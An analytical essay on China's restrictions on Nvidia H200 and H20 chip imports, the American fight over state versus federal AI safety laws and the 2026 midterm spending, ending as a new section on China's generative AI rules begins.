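Chinese AI companies want far more chips than they can get. By the end of 2025 they had ordered over two million H200s, nearly three times Nvidia's stock, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. But Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the weaker H20 after Trump allowed its sale in July 2025, and they kept most H200s out of the country after he allowed their sale in December.

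### Warnings, notices and customs checks

China's security agencies acted first. On July 21, 2025, a week after Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip in China, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that foreign chips might contain "backdoors," hidden features that let a manufacturer control a device remotely. Ten days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors.

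A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. A formal cybersecurity review would have been more serious and would have needed approval from the party commission above the CAC. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its chips from their supply chains.

In August the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies to stop ordering the H20 until a national security review was over. The NDRC asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. These notices were informal. They discouraged using the H20 most strongly for government or security work but did not ban it outright, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported. Sales still all but stopped, and Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese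 AI chip market had fallen to zero.

The next target was the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the American rules. In September the CAC told companies to stop testing it and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Customs officers then began strict checks at major ports. The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports, FT reports* describes how they later extended the checks to all advanced chips that breached American export controls, which in effect helped to enforce American law. Customs officers had rarely asked where a chip came from as long as the importer paid the duty, according to Chinascope (2025).

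The H200 was harder to refuse because no Chinese chip matched it for training. Officials held emergency meetings in December 2025, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that the NDRC and MIIT asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they wanted and what for. In mid-January officials told technology companies not to buy the chip unless necessary, and customs told its agents that the H200 could not enter China. Officials gave no reasons for the instructions, which one of Reuters's sources called "basically a ban for now."

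Two weeks later officials approved purchases by the same three companies, but the terms were so restrictive that the companies were not yet placing orders, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) reported that buyers had to keep to a fixed ratio of Nvidia to Chinese chips.

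The United States caused some of the delay. In early February Nvidia had still not accepted Washington's conditions for selling to ByteDance, which included checks to keep the chips from the Chinese military, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) reported that by March Nvidia had licences and Chinese orders and was restarting H200 production. In May it still had no revenue from the chip in China. Chinese officials relaxed their position somewhat in July, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained why they needed them, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

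### How many chips arrived

On July 14, 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that Nvidia had shipped "very few" H200s to mainland China and Hong Kong, a quantity he called "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Shipments then rose, and in the quarter to October 25 Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200 (Financial Express, 2026, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). But most H200s apparently stayed in Hong Kong, where Reuters found a large stock in November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, published by CNA).

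| Date | Measure | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Chinese orders for the H200 | Over 2,000,000 | The Standard |
| January 2026 | Conditional approvals by Chinese officials | Over 400,000 | The Standard |
| May 2026 | American licences for the H200 and similar chips | 879,868 | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| July 2026 | Possible total of Chinese approvals under the new policy | Under 200,000 | The Straits Times |
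| November 2026 | H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | CNA |
| November 2026 | H200s obtained by each of several large internet companies | About 10,000 | CNA |

These figures don't fit together well. At the reported price of about $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 89,000 H200s, while the 600,000 in Hong Kong would cost $16 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales by October 25, or Reuters's two sources may have overestimated the stock. Deliveries of 10,000 each to "several" companies would total tens of thousands, which is closer to Nvidia's sales. A reasonable guess is that fewer than 100,000 licensed H200s had reached the mainland by November, at most about one in nine of those BIS had approved by May.

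When Nvidia stopped shipping these chips in November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

### Who gains and who loses in China

Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers gain customers who would rather buy from Nvidia. American controls may help them in a similar way. In *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*, Sen cites the strategist Shay Boloor, who said that Washington's curbs on memory and chipmaking equipment could speed up the development of Chinese alternatives by giving Chinese suppliers a larger captive market. Chinese chipmakers can gain even when Chinese officials let H200s in, if buyers must also order Chinese chips with each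 purchase.

The refusal raises costs for China's AI developers. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Developers have little room to object publicly because the CAC can fine them and also runs the testing and registration of their models.

The NDRC and MIIT each have conflicting aims. The NDRC leads AI Plus, which needs a lot of computing power, but it also wants Chinese industry to depend less on foreign suppliers. MIIT wants Chinese factories to use AI and Chinese chipmakers to prosper. These conflicts may explain why policy wavered between bans and partial approvals. The security agencies have less reason to waver, because they would probably be blamed if a ministry used a compromised chip but not if a chatbot ran more slowly. Yet some buyers with security concerns of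 their own wanted the H200. Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025) cites a Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, which found that elite universities and entities affiliated with the Chinese military had tried to get the chip through unofficial channels.

### What self-reliance has produced

China has spent heavily on making its own chips. Its national chip investment fund, set up in 2014, raised a third round of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. Officials also create demand for Chinese products by barring state-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips and requiring companies that build chip factories to show that at least half of their equipment is Chinese. The long-term goal is 100%, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*.

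Chinese AI chips are better at running finished models (inference) than at training new ones. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, so slow connections or unreliable software waste much of their computing power. Inference can run on much smaller groups of chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C can do both, but Nvidia's H200 is considerably more efficient for large-scale training. In December 2025, Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, told Reuters that China's leading models still relied on Nvidia for training.

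Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes. Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though his role gave him some reason to estimate low. Even if output had tripled by late 2026, it would be less than a third of the number of H200s that Chinese companies had ordered. American restrictions on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI processor, limit how quickly Huawei can expand production.

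Chinese demand for Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful chip that complies with American export rules, also suggests a shortage. Chinese companies had ordered about six million by November 2026, worth some $70 billion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*. They expected to receive only about 1% of their orders within four months because Nvidia could not make enough. Buyers often over-order when they expect rationing, so true demand may be much lower, but they would hardly order so many if they could get enough Chinese chips.

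### Self-reliance, bargaining or distrust

In July 2026, Chinese officials offered limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference. This is roughly what one would expect if self-reliance were the main motive, since officials would then be strictest where Chinese chips could do the job. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) called this a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the training shortage while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Requiring companies to buy Chinese chips alongside Nvidia's served the same purpose.

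The RTX Pro 5500 could complicate this explanation. It is weaker than the H200, so it competes more directly with Chinese chips. If officials admit millions of RTX Pro 5500s while still holding back the H200, protecting Huawei can't be their only aim.

Another possibility is that Beijing refused the chips to get something better. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group told Reuters in January that Beijing was seeking bigger concessions on American technology controls, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips*. The timing offers some support for this. Trump offered the H200 four months after Chinese officials began discouraging the H20, and *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* reports that some experts thought Beijing hoped to get Blackwell the same way. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip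 imports* (2026) described the January approvals as a sign of warmer relations before Trump's planned visit. A Senate Banking Committee document quotes Trump saying that the H200 "did come up" during his visit to China in May, and the July easing followed.

However, China could have bought the H200s and still asked for Blackwell. Refusing them also put little pressure on Washington, because Nvidia has more demand elsewhere than it can meet.

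China has much more leverage through rare earths, the metals used to make magnets for electric motors and guided missiles. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. When it began requiring export licences for several of them in April 2025, foreign carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks. Lutnick said the US had allowed H20 sales as part of a deal to restart magnet exports, and ARPU, a newsletter, describes the deal similarly. China's commerce ministry denied that it had asked for the H20. If China did trade magnets for the chip, it seems odd that within weeks its officials began warning companies against buying it.

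Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have contributed to China's refusal. On July 15, 2025, he told CNBC that the United States would sell China only its fourth-best chip, so that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack." Some senior Chinese leaders found this insulting, according to the Financial Times, and regulators began looking for ways to restrict purchases. His remark also strengthened the case for self-reliance, because he had described dependence as the purpose of the sale.

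Distrust of the hardware explains the events of July and August 2025 fairly well. Congress was considering a bill to require location tracking in exported chips, and Trump's AI Action Plan endorsed studying the idea. Chinese officials also discouraged the H20 most strongly for government work, where a backdoor would do the most damage. But if they had been convinced that Nvidia could disable its chips remotely, they would probably not have let Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek train their most important models on the H200. They had better grounds to distrust American policy, because after Washington's reversals over the H20, any company that relied on Nvidia had to worry about another reversal.

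Self-reliance therefore explains the most, and American unpredictability made it more attractive. Bargaining may have affected when officials tightened and relaxed the restrictions.

### How urgently Beijing wants frontier AI

Leaving the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong suggests that Chinese leaders will accept slower progress in AI for the sake of a domestic chip industry. If Xi and his advisers believed that the country leading in AI over the next two or three years would gain a decisive advantage, they would presumably want every H200 they could get. The chips in Hong Kong are almost 300 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. They would have eased China's shortage considerably, though without matching American computing power. By total processing performance, they equal about 264,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, and a single data centre can use more than 400,000 chips of that generation.

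Chinese leaders may have worried more about plentiful H200s depriving Huawei of the orders it needs to improve than about another American ban. Fear of a ban does not fully explain the decision, because companies that expect to lose a supplier usually stockpile, as Huawei did before American restrictions cut off its chips in 2020. An H200 in a Chinese data centre would keep working after a ban unless Nvidia could shut it down remotely.

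Another interpretation is that China lost little by refusing the chips, because its companies could get Nvidia chips in other ways. Smugglers sold almost $1 billion worth in China in three months of 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in Wccftech's *China Escalates Crackdown on NVIDIA AI Chips*. Computing power rented abroad was probably worth far more. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the American rule of November 2026 against such rentals could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. By comparison, all the chips that BIS had licensed for direct sale by May would have cost about $24 billion at the H200's price. If Jefferies is even roughly right, Chinese developers had access to more computing power through rentals than Beijing was turning away, and the refusal is much weaker evidence of Beijing's sense of urgency.

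This reading has some problems. The port checks of October 2025 made smuggling harder, which a government relying on smuggled chips would be unlikely to do. H200 server prices tripled, which suggests that smuggling and rentals did not meet demand even before the November rule. Even if other sources allowed China to do without the chips, officials still needed a reason to refuse them.

The November rule, which may force many foreign data centres to end their contracts with Chinese companies by February 2027, will help to show why Beijing has refused the chips. If Beijing then admits those waiting in Hong Kong, it could probably refuse them before only because Chinese companies had cheap alternatives. If it keeps refusing them, it must care a great deal about protecting its chipmakers. China's commerce ministry initially responded to the rule by promising unspecified countermeasures.

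### Whether another government would have refused

China sought self-reliance before Xi took power. A 2006 national plan, issued under his predecessor Hu Jintao, called for "indigenous innovation" and less dependence on foreign technology. Xi has put more money and political pressure behind that goal, but another Communist Party leader who had watched Washington cut off Huawei would quite possibly have done the same.

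Elected governments also refuse a rival's hardware. The United States restricted Huawei's telecoms equipment over similar fears, but its rules were public and Congress paid small carriers to replace the equipment. Chinese officials instead relied on informal notices, which they changed without explanation. An elected government would probably have found it harder to keep its largest technology companies short of the chips they most wanted. Huang got the American ban on the H20 reversed in three months. Alibaba and ByteDance asked Nvidia about the H200 in December 2025, but Beijing still had not approved large-scale imports 11 months later.

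## The American fight over state AI laws

Only the federal government can restrict chip exports, but states can regulate the safety of AI models. Congress has passed no law on frontier models. State laws carry fines, unlike the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Since 2024, Republicans, Democrats and AI companies have each disagreed among themselves about whether states should be allowed to regulate model safety.

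### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

Most of the leading American AI developers are based in California. In August 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

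OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk, who owns an AI company, supported it. Some of the best-known opponents were Democrats. Nancy Pelosi criticised the bill, and eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost when a smaller model could do as much harm if put to a dangerous use.

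A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing about safety. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating a weaker version close to SB 53.

| Bill | Main duties of large developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plan, shutdown capability, outside audits; liability for catastrophic harm | Newsom (Democrat) vetoed it in September 2024 |
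| California SB 53 | Published safety plan; reports of serious incidents within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety plan; reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Hochul (Democrat) signed it in December 2025; it takes effect in January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 | Published safety and child-protection plans; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblowers' right to sue | It died in the Republican-controlled state Senate in 2026 |

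Other states continued to consider AI laws in 2026, including Illinois, where legislators took up SB 315. California's SB 813, which Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, instead proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, who would get some protection from lawsuits in return.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a shorter moratorium with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, its main supporter, but she withdrew from the deal and led the effort to remove the provision. The margin overstates senators' opposition to preemption, because once the deal collapsed the moratorium was certain to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

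Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. Trump then signed his order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. It put at risk the part of states' federal broadband grants not needed for building networks. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these steps is a statute. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither a president nor the commission has the authority to override state law.

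The administration may have influenced states even without a court victory. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 regulated institutions that use AI to make decisions about people, such as in hiring. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. The lawsuits may have made little difference, though, because Polis, a Democrat, had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it.

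The evidence from Utah is clearer. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wrote the AI bill HB 286, and a House committee approved it without dissent. In February the White House told the Republican majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

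### Republicans, Democrats and companies on both sides

Republicans disagree mostly over who should have the power to regulate AI. Trump and Cruz want a single national policy, while many Republicans in state government don't want to lose their authority to Washington. In June 2025, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Ron DeSantis of Florida also opposed preemption, and Byron Donalds, the Republican who will succeed him, supported state regulation during his campaign.

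Democrats disagree more about how strict the rules should be. Wiener and Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, wanted stricter rules than their governors would sign. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts worked with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. Less than two weeks later, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze.

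Party still affects which laws pass. Democratic governors signed the frontier AI laws in California and New York, and the most prominent Republican bill failed after a Republican White House opposed it.

Most AI companies would rather follow one federal standard than fifty state laws, but they disagree about how demanding it should be and what states should do in the meantime. In March 2025 Google asked the administration to preempt state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state rules could weaken America's lead. Anthropic also prefers federal rules, but it endorsed SB 53 because it did not want to wait for Congress. The law requires few changes from Anthropic, which already published a safety plan, and may require more from its less careful competitors.

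### What the campaign funds spent

The companies' disagreement carried into the 2026 elections through two rival networks of super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, got much of its money from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules. Its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

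| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Spending on Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Of those, elected | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own total. They overstate Leading the Future's success, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats and would have won anyway. Sledge found from federal records that by late October the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races.

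Bores's race, a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June, was the most expensive for both networks. He lost, although his supporters at Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. The victory cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again.

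Leading the Future had less success in the general election. A fund linked to it spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million supporting Donalds in Florida, but he later came out for the state regulation that its donors oppose.

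Both networks spent much less than Musk, who put more than $445 million into the elections. But a group that mainly wants to stop legislation doesn't need to elect a majority, and can gain a lot from access to a few senators.

### What voters told pollsters

Voters had stronger feelings about data centres than about AI safety plans. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. In addition, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community. Two-thirds of voters told the same pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found large majorities against local construction. However, people can call any number of issues "major",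 and the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher among voters' concerns.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, published in Talking Points Memo, reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults about building data centres in their communities. It found that 65% were opposed, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. If about a third of the sample were Republicans, the margin of error for their figure would be about five points either way, so Republicans may be evenly split. The researchers also asked people to give their reasons in their own words. Environmental harm came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

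Opposition to data centres is therefore weak evidence of support for laws like SB 53, which do nothing about water use or electricity bills. The October survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI is better evidence, but "more regulation" could mean anything from child safety rules to a ban on data centres.

The August survey also found that people who opposed data centres favoured Democratic candidates for the House by 48% to 25%, and some association remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. The researchers think the issue may have hurt Republicans, but people who dislike Trump could also have turned against data centres because he promotes them.

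Politicians acted as though the issue could cost them their seats. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the centre of AI development, but during his campaign he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. He lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. Democrats with similar positions also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict data centres, including a ban on building them in Ohio.

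### The China argument in American politics

The moratorium's supporters had warned in 2025 that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind such warnings, that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead of its rival.

Politicians in both parties talk about AI as a race. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said of China that America should "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said, "we want to win against China." Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned in 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead" and set the rules for AI. In his farewell address, Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing the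 technology.

But Biden and Cruz used the rivalry for different purposes. Biden warned in the same speech that AI could create new threats without safeguards, and Democrats have often argued that good rules would help America lead. The quotations show that both parties see China as a rival, but not that both think the rivalry rules out regulation. Companies differ in the same way. Anthropic supports state safety laws, and it also told the administration that it wanted to help strengthen American dominance in AI.

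Abiri argues that giving up regulation to win the race makes sense only if three things are true.

1. A short period of faster development must produce a lasting lead. He cites a public ranking in which people compare answers from two models. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.
2. Rules must slow developers enough to affect the race. He replies that well-designed regulation often helps innovation, but much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules, and a car factory is a doubtful guide to an AI laboratory.
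3. Getting there first must bring more security than hasty development takes away. He thinks it does the reverse, because rivals obtain the same dangerous capabilities months later, and in the meantime nobody has built the safeguards.

The third condition is the hardest to judge. If a laboratory could use its best model to speed up its own research, a lead of a few months might grow instead of disappearing, and arriving first could matter a great deal. Carelessness would also be more dangerous, because the laboratory would have less time to notice that something had gone wrong.

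The China argument has persuaded the president more than Congress. A few phone calls delayed Trump's AI order for weeks in May 2026, and he raises the race with China throughout his case for preemption. Congress heard the same argument twice in 2025 and rejected preemption both times. One likely reason is that legislators and governors also hear from parents, musicians and people who live near data centres, for whom China is a distant concern.

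How well the argument works on voters is unclear, because neither the NBC exit poll nor the August survey tested it. To test it well, researchers could ask one random group whether they support an AI safety law, and ask another the same question after telling them the law might help China catch up. The election suggests only that a party can win while many of its candidates campaign against AI companies.

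### What safety rules would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much safety laws would reduce America's lead. He considered SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law with similar duties.

He starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power, which he thinks amounts to a lead of one to two years. He then estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might have to pay $25 million for such tests. He expected training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He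 adds perhaps another 1% for the next set of rules that safety advocates are likely to want.

With costs 2% higher, a company that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's largest could train one 9.8 times the size (10 ÷ 1.02). If each tenfold increase in computing power is worth one to two years, this reduction sets the company back three to six days.

Alexander also considers the possibility that he is badly wrong, and that ten different rules each add 10% to training costs. Those costs would then double, and the advantage would fall from tenfold to fivefold. On the same assumptions, that would mean a loss of about four to seven months, which would matter.

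His estimate of the lead now looks too high. Epoch AI's average gap is four months, and AISI's range on cyber skills is four to seven months, both well short of a year. Even with a shorter lead, a 2% increase in spending would take away less than 1% of it, or about a day out of four months.

A shorter lead matters much more if a rule forces companies to wait. The order that Trump put off in May included a 90-day review period, which is three quarters of a four-month lead. The lead lost would be smaller than that, because a company can train its next model while officials examine the current one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require official approval before a release.

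Alexander predicted that safety advocates would next ask for independent audits, and by July 2026 a bipartisan bill in the House included them. He also thought chip exports mattered far more than safety laws. Citing projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, he warned that large sales to China could cut the American advantage to about two to one. Trump allowed sales of H200 chips the following month, but the Chinese government then kept most of them out.

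He therefore doubts that opponents of safety rules are mainly worried about China. His example is David Sacks, who opposed AI safety regulation while advising Trump on AI and also worked to loosen chip controls. Sacks could hold both positions consistently if he believed that rules slow American companies and that chip sales keep China dependent on those companies. But someone who fears losing 2% of computing power should be at least as worried about exports that could remove most of the advantage.

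Alexander and Abiri reach similar conclusions from conflicting evidence. Alexander thinks America's lead is large enough to allow for safety rules. Abiri sees little point in sacrificing safety for a lead that competitors can close within months. If the recent measurements are right, Abiri is more accurate about the size of the lead, and Alexander's argument has to rely on the low cost of the rules.

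### The case that regulation endangers the lead

A critic can accept Alexander's arithmetic for SB 53 and still worry about the combined effect of state laws. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. If states define AI differently or make conflicting demands, a company needs lawyers to work out how to comply with every state's laws. OpenAI can afford the lawyers, but a small company might withdraw from some states. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, made this argument at a debate in Washington on December 1, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

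State laws might harm the adoption of AI across the economy rather than the training of models. Alexander thinks adoption is where China is most likely to win. The original Colorado law required schools, hospitals and employers to assess every year whether the AI they used in decisions was discriminating, and to let people appeal. He fears that such duties would discourage small organisations from using AI. A large advantage in computing power would not make up for that, because even the best model is of limited use to a country whose businesses are afraid to use it.

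Critics also point out that regulation tends to expand. California's first successful law mainly required disclosure, and politicians are now discussing audits. If each new rule seems to cost little by itself, legislators may not notice that the total cost has become high. With an American lead over China of only a few months, they would have little time to correct the mistake.

The tech trade group CCIA estimates that federal preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging what frontier safety laws cost.

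The argument is fairly strong against laws like Colorado's original one, and against fifty incompatible sets of rules. It is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are similar and apply their main duties to a handful of very large companies. A single federal law would resolve conflicts between state rules whether it was strict or lenient, so those conflicts are not a reason to prefer a weak national standard.

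### Preemption after the midterms

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026 with supporters from both parties. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. It would require independent audits, incident reports and plans for managing catastrophic risks, with the heaviest duties on the largest companies. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. They could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI. Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans while keeping the United States the global leader in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

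The midterms changed the terms of that bargain. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption," which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

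A federal floor gives the industry much less than it wanted, because California could still pass stricter rules. Butler supports building on the strongest state laws, while Schruers wants one harmonised approach. Fiefia would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and let the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all vote together, they need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and Trump could still veto the bill. Leading the Future has pointed to the 60-vote rule as a reason for its opponents to compromise. But the rule also stops Republicans from preempting state laws, which remain in force if Congress does nothing.

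More states are now likely to pass AI laws. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. They also won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which gives them more officials willing to defend such laws in court. Wiener, who wrote a state AI law, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's, will join the House. Companies could once have waited for Washington to override the states, but they may now do better to accept a fairly strict federal law in exchange for real preemption.

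On preemption, the individual president has probably mattered more than the president's party. A Democratic president would probably not have sued Colorado or opposed a safety bill in Utah, since the Biden administration made no comparable effort to block state AI laws. But a Democrat would have heard the same complaints about fifty sets of rules, and might well have supported a federal law that limited the states, as Trahan did. A Republican like DeSantis might have left AI regulation to the states.

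That may change as AI becomes a larger issue in elections. Trump has tied his party to data centres and an unpopular industry, and Democrats have learned that they can win by attacking both. Some cooperation continues. In November, Democrats and Republicans founded a House AI safety caucus, which has more than two dozen members. But if Trahan's bill goes forward without Obernolte, the main federal proposal on frontier AI will become a Democratic one.

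## China's rules for generative AI

Unlike the United States, China has binding national rules for generative AI. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, require a company to file a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering it to the public. The CAC published a strict draft in April 2023, then issued a much looser final version in July with six other agencies, including the planning ministry, the NDRC.

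### How the CAC writes a rule

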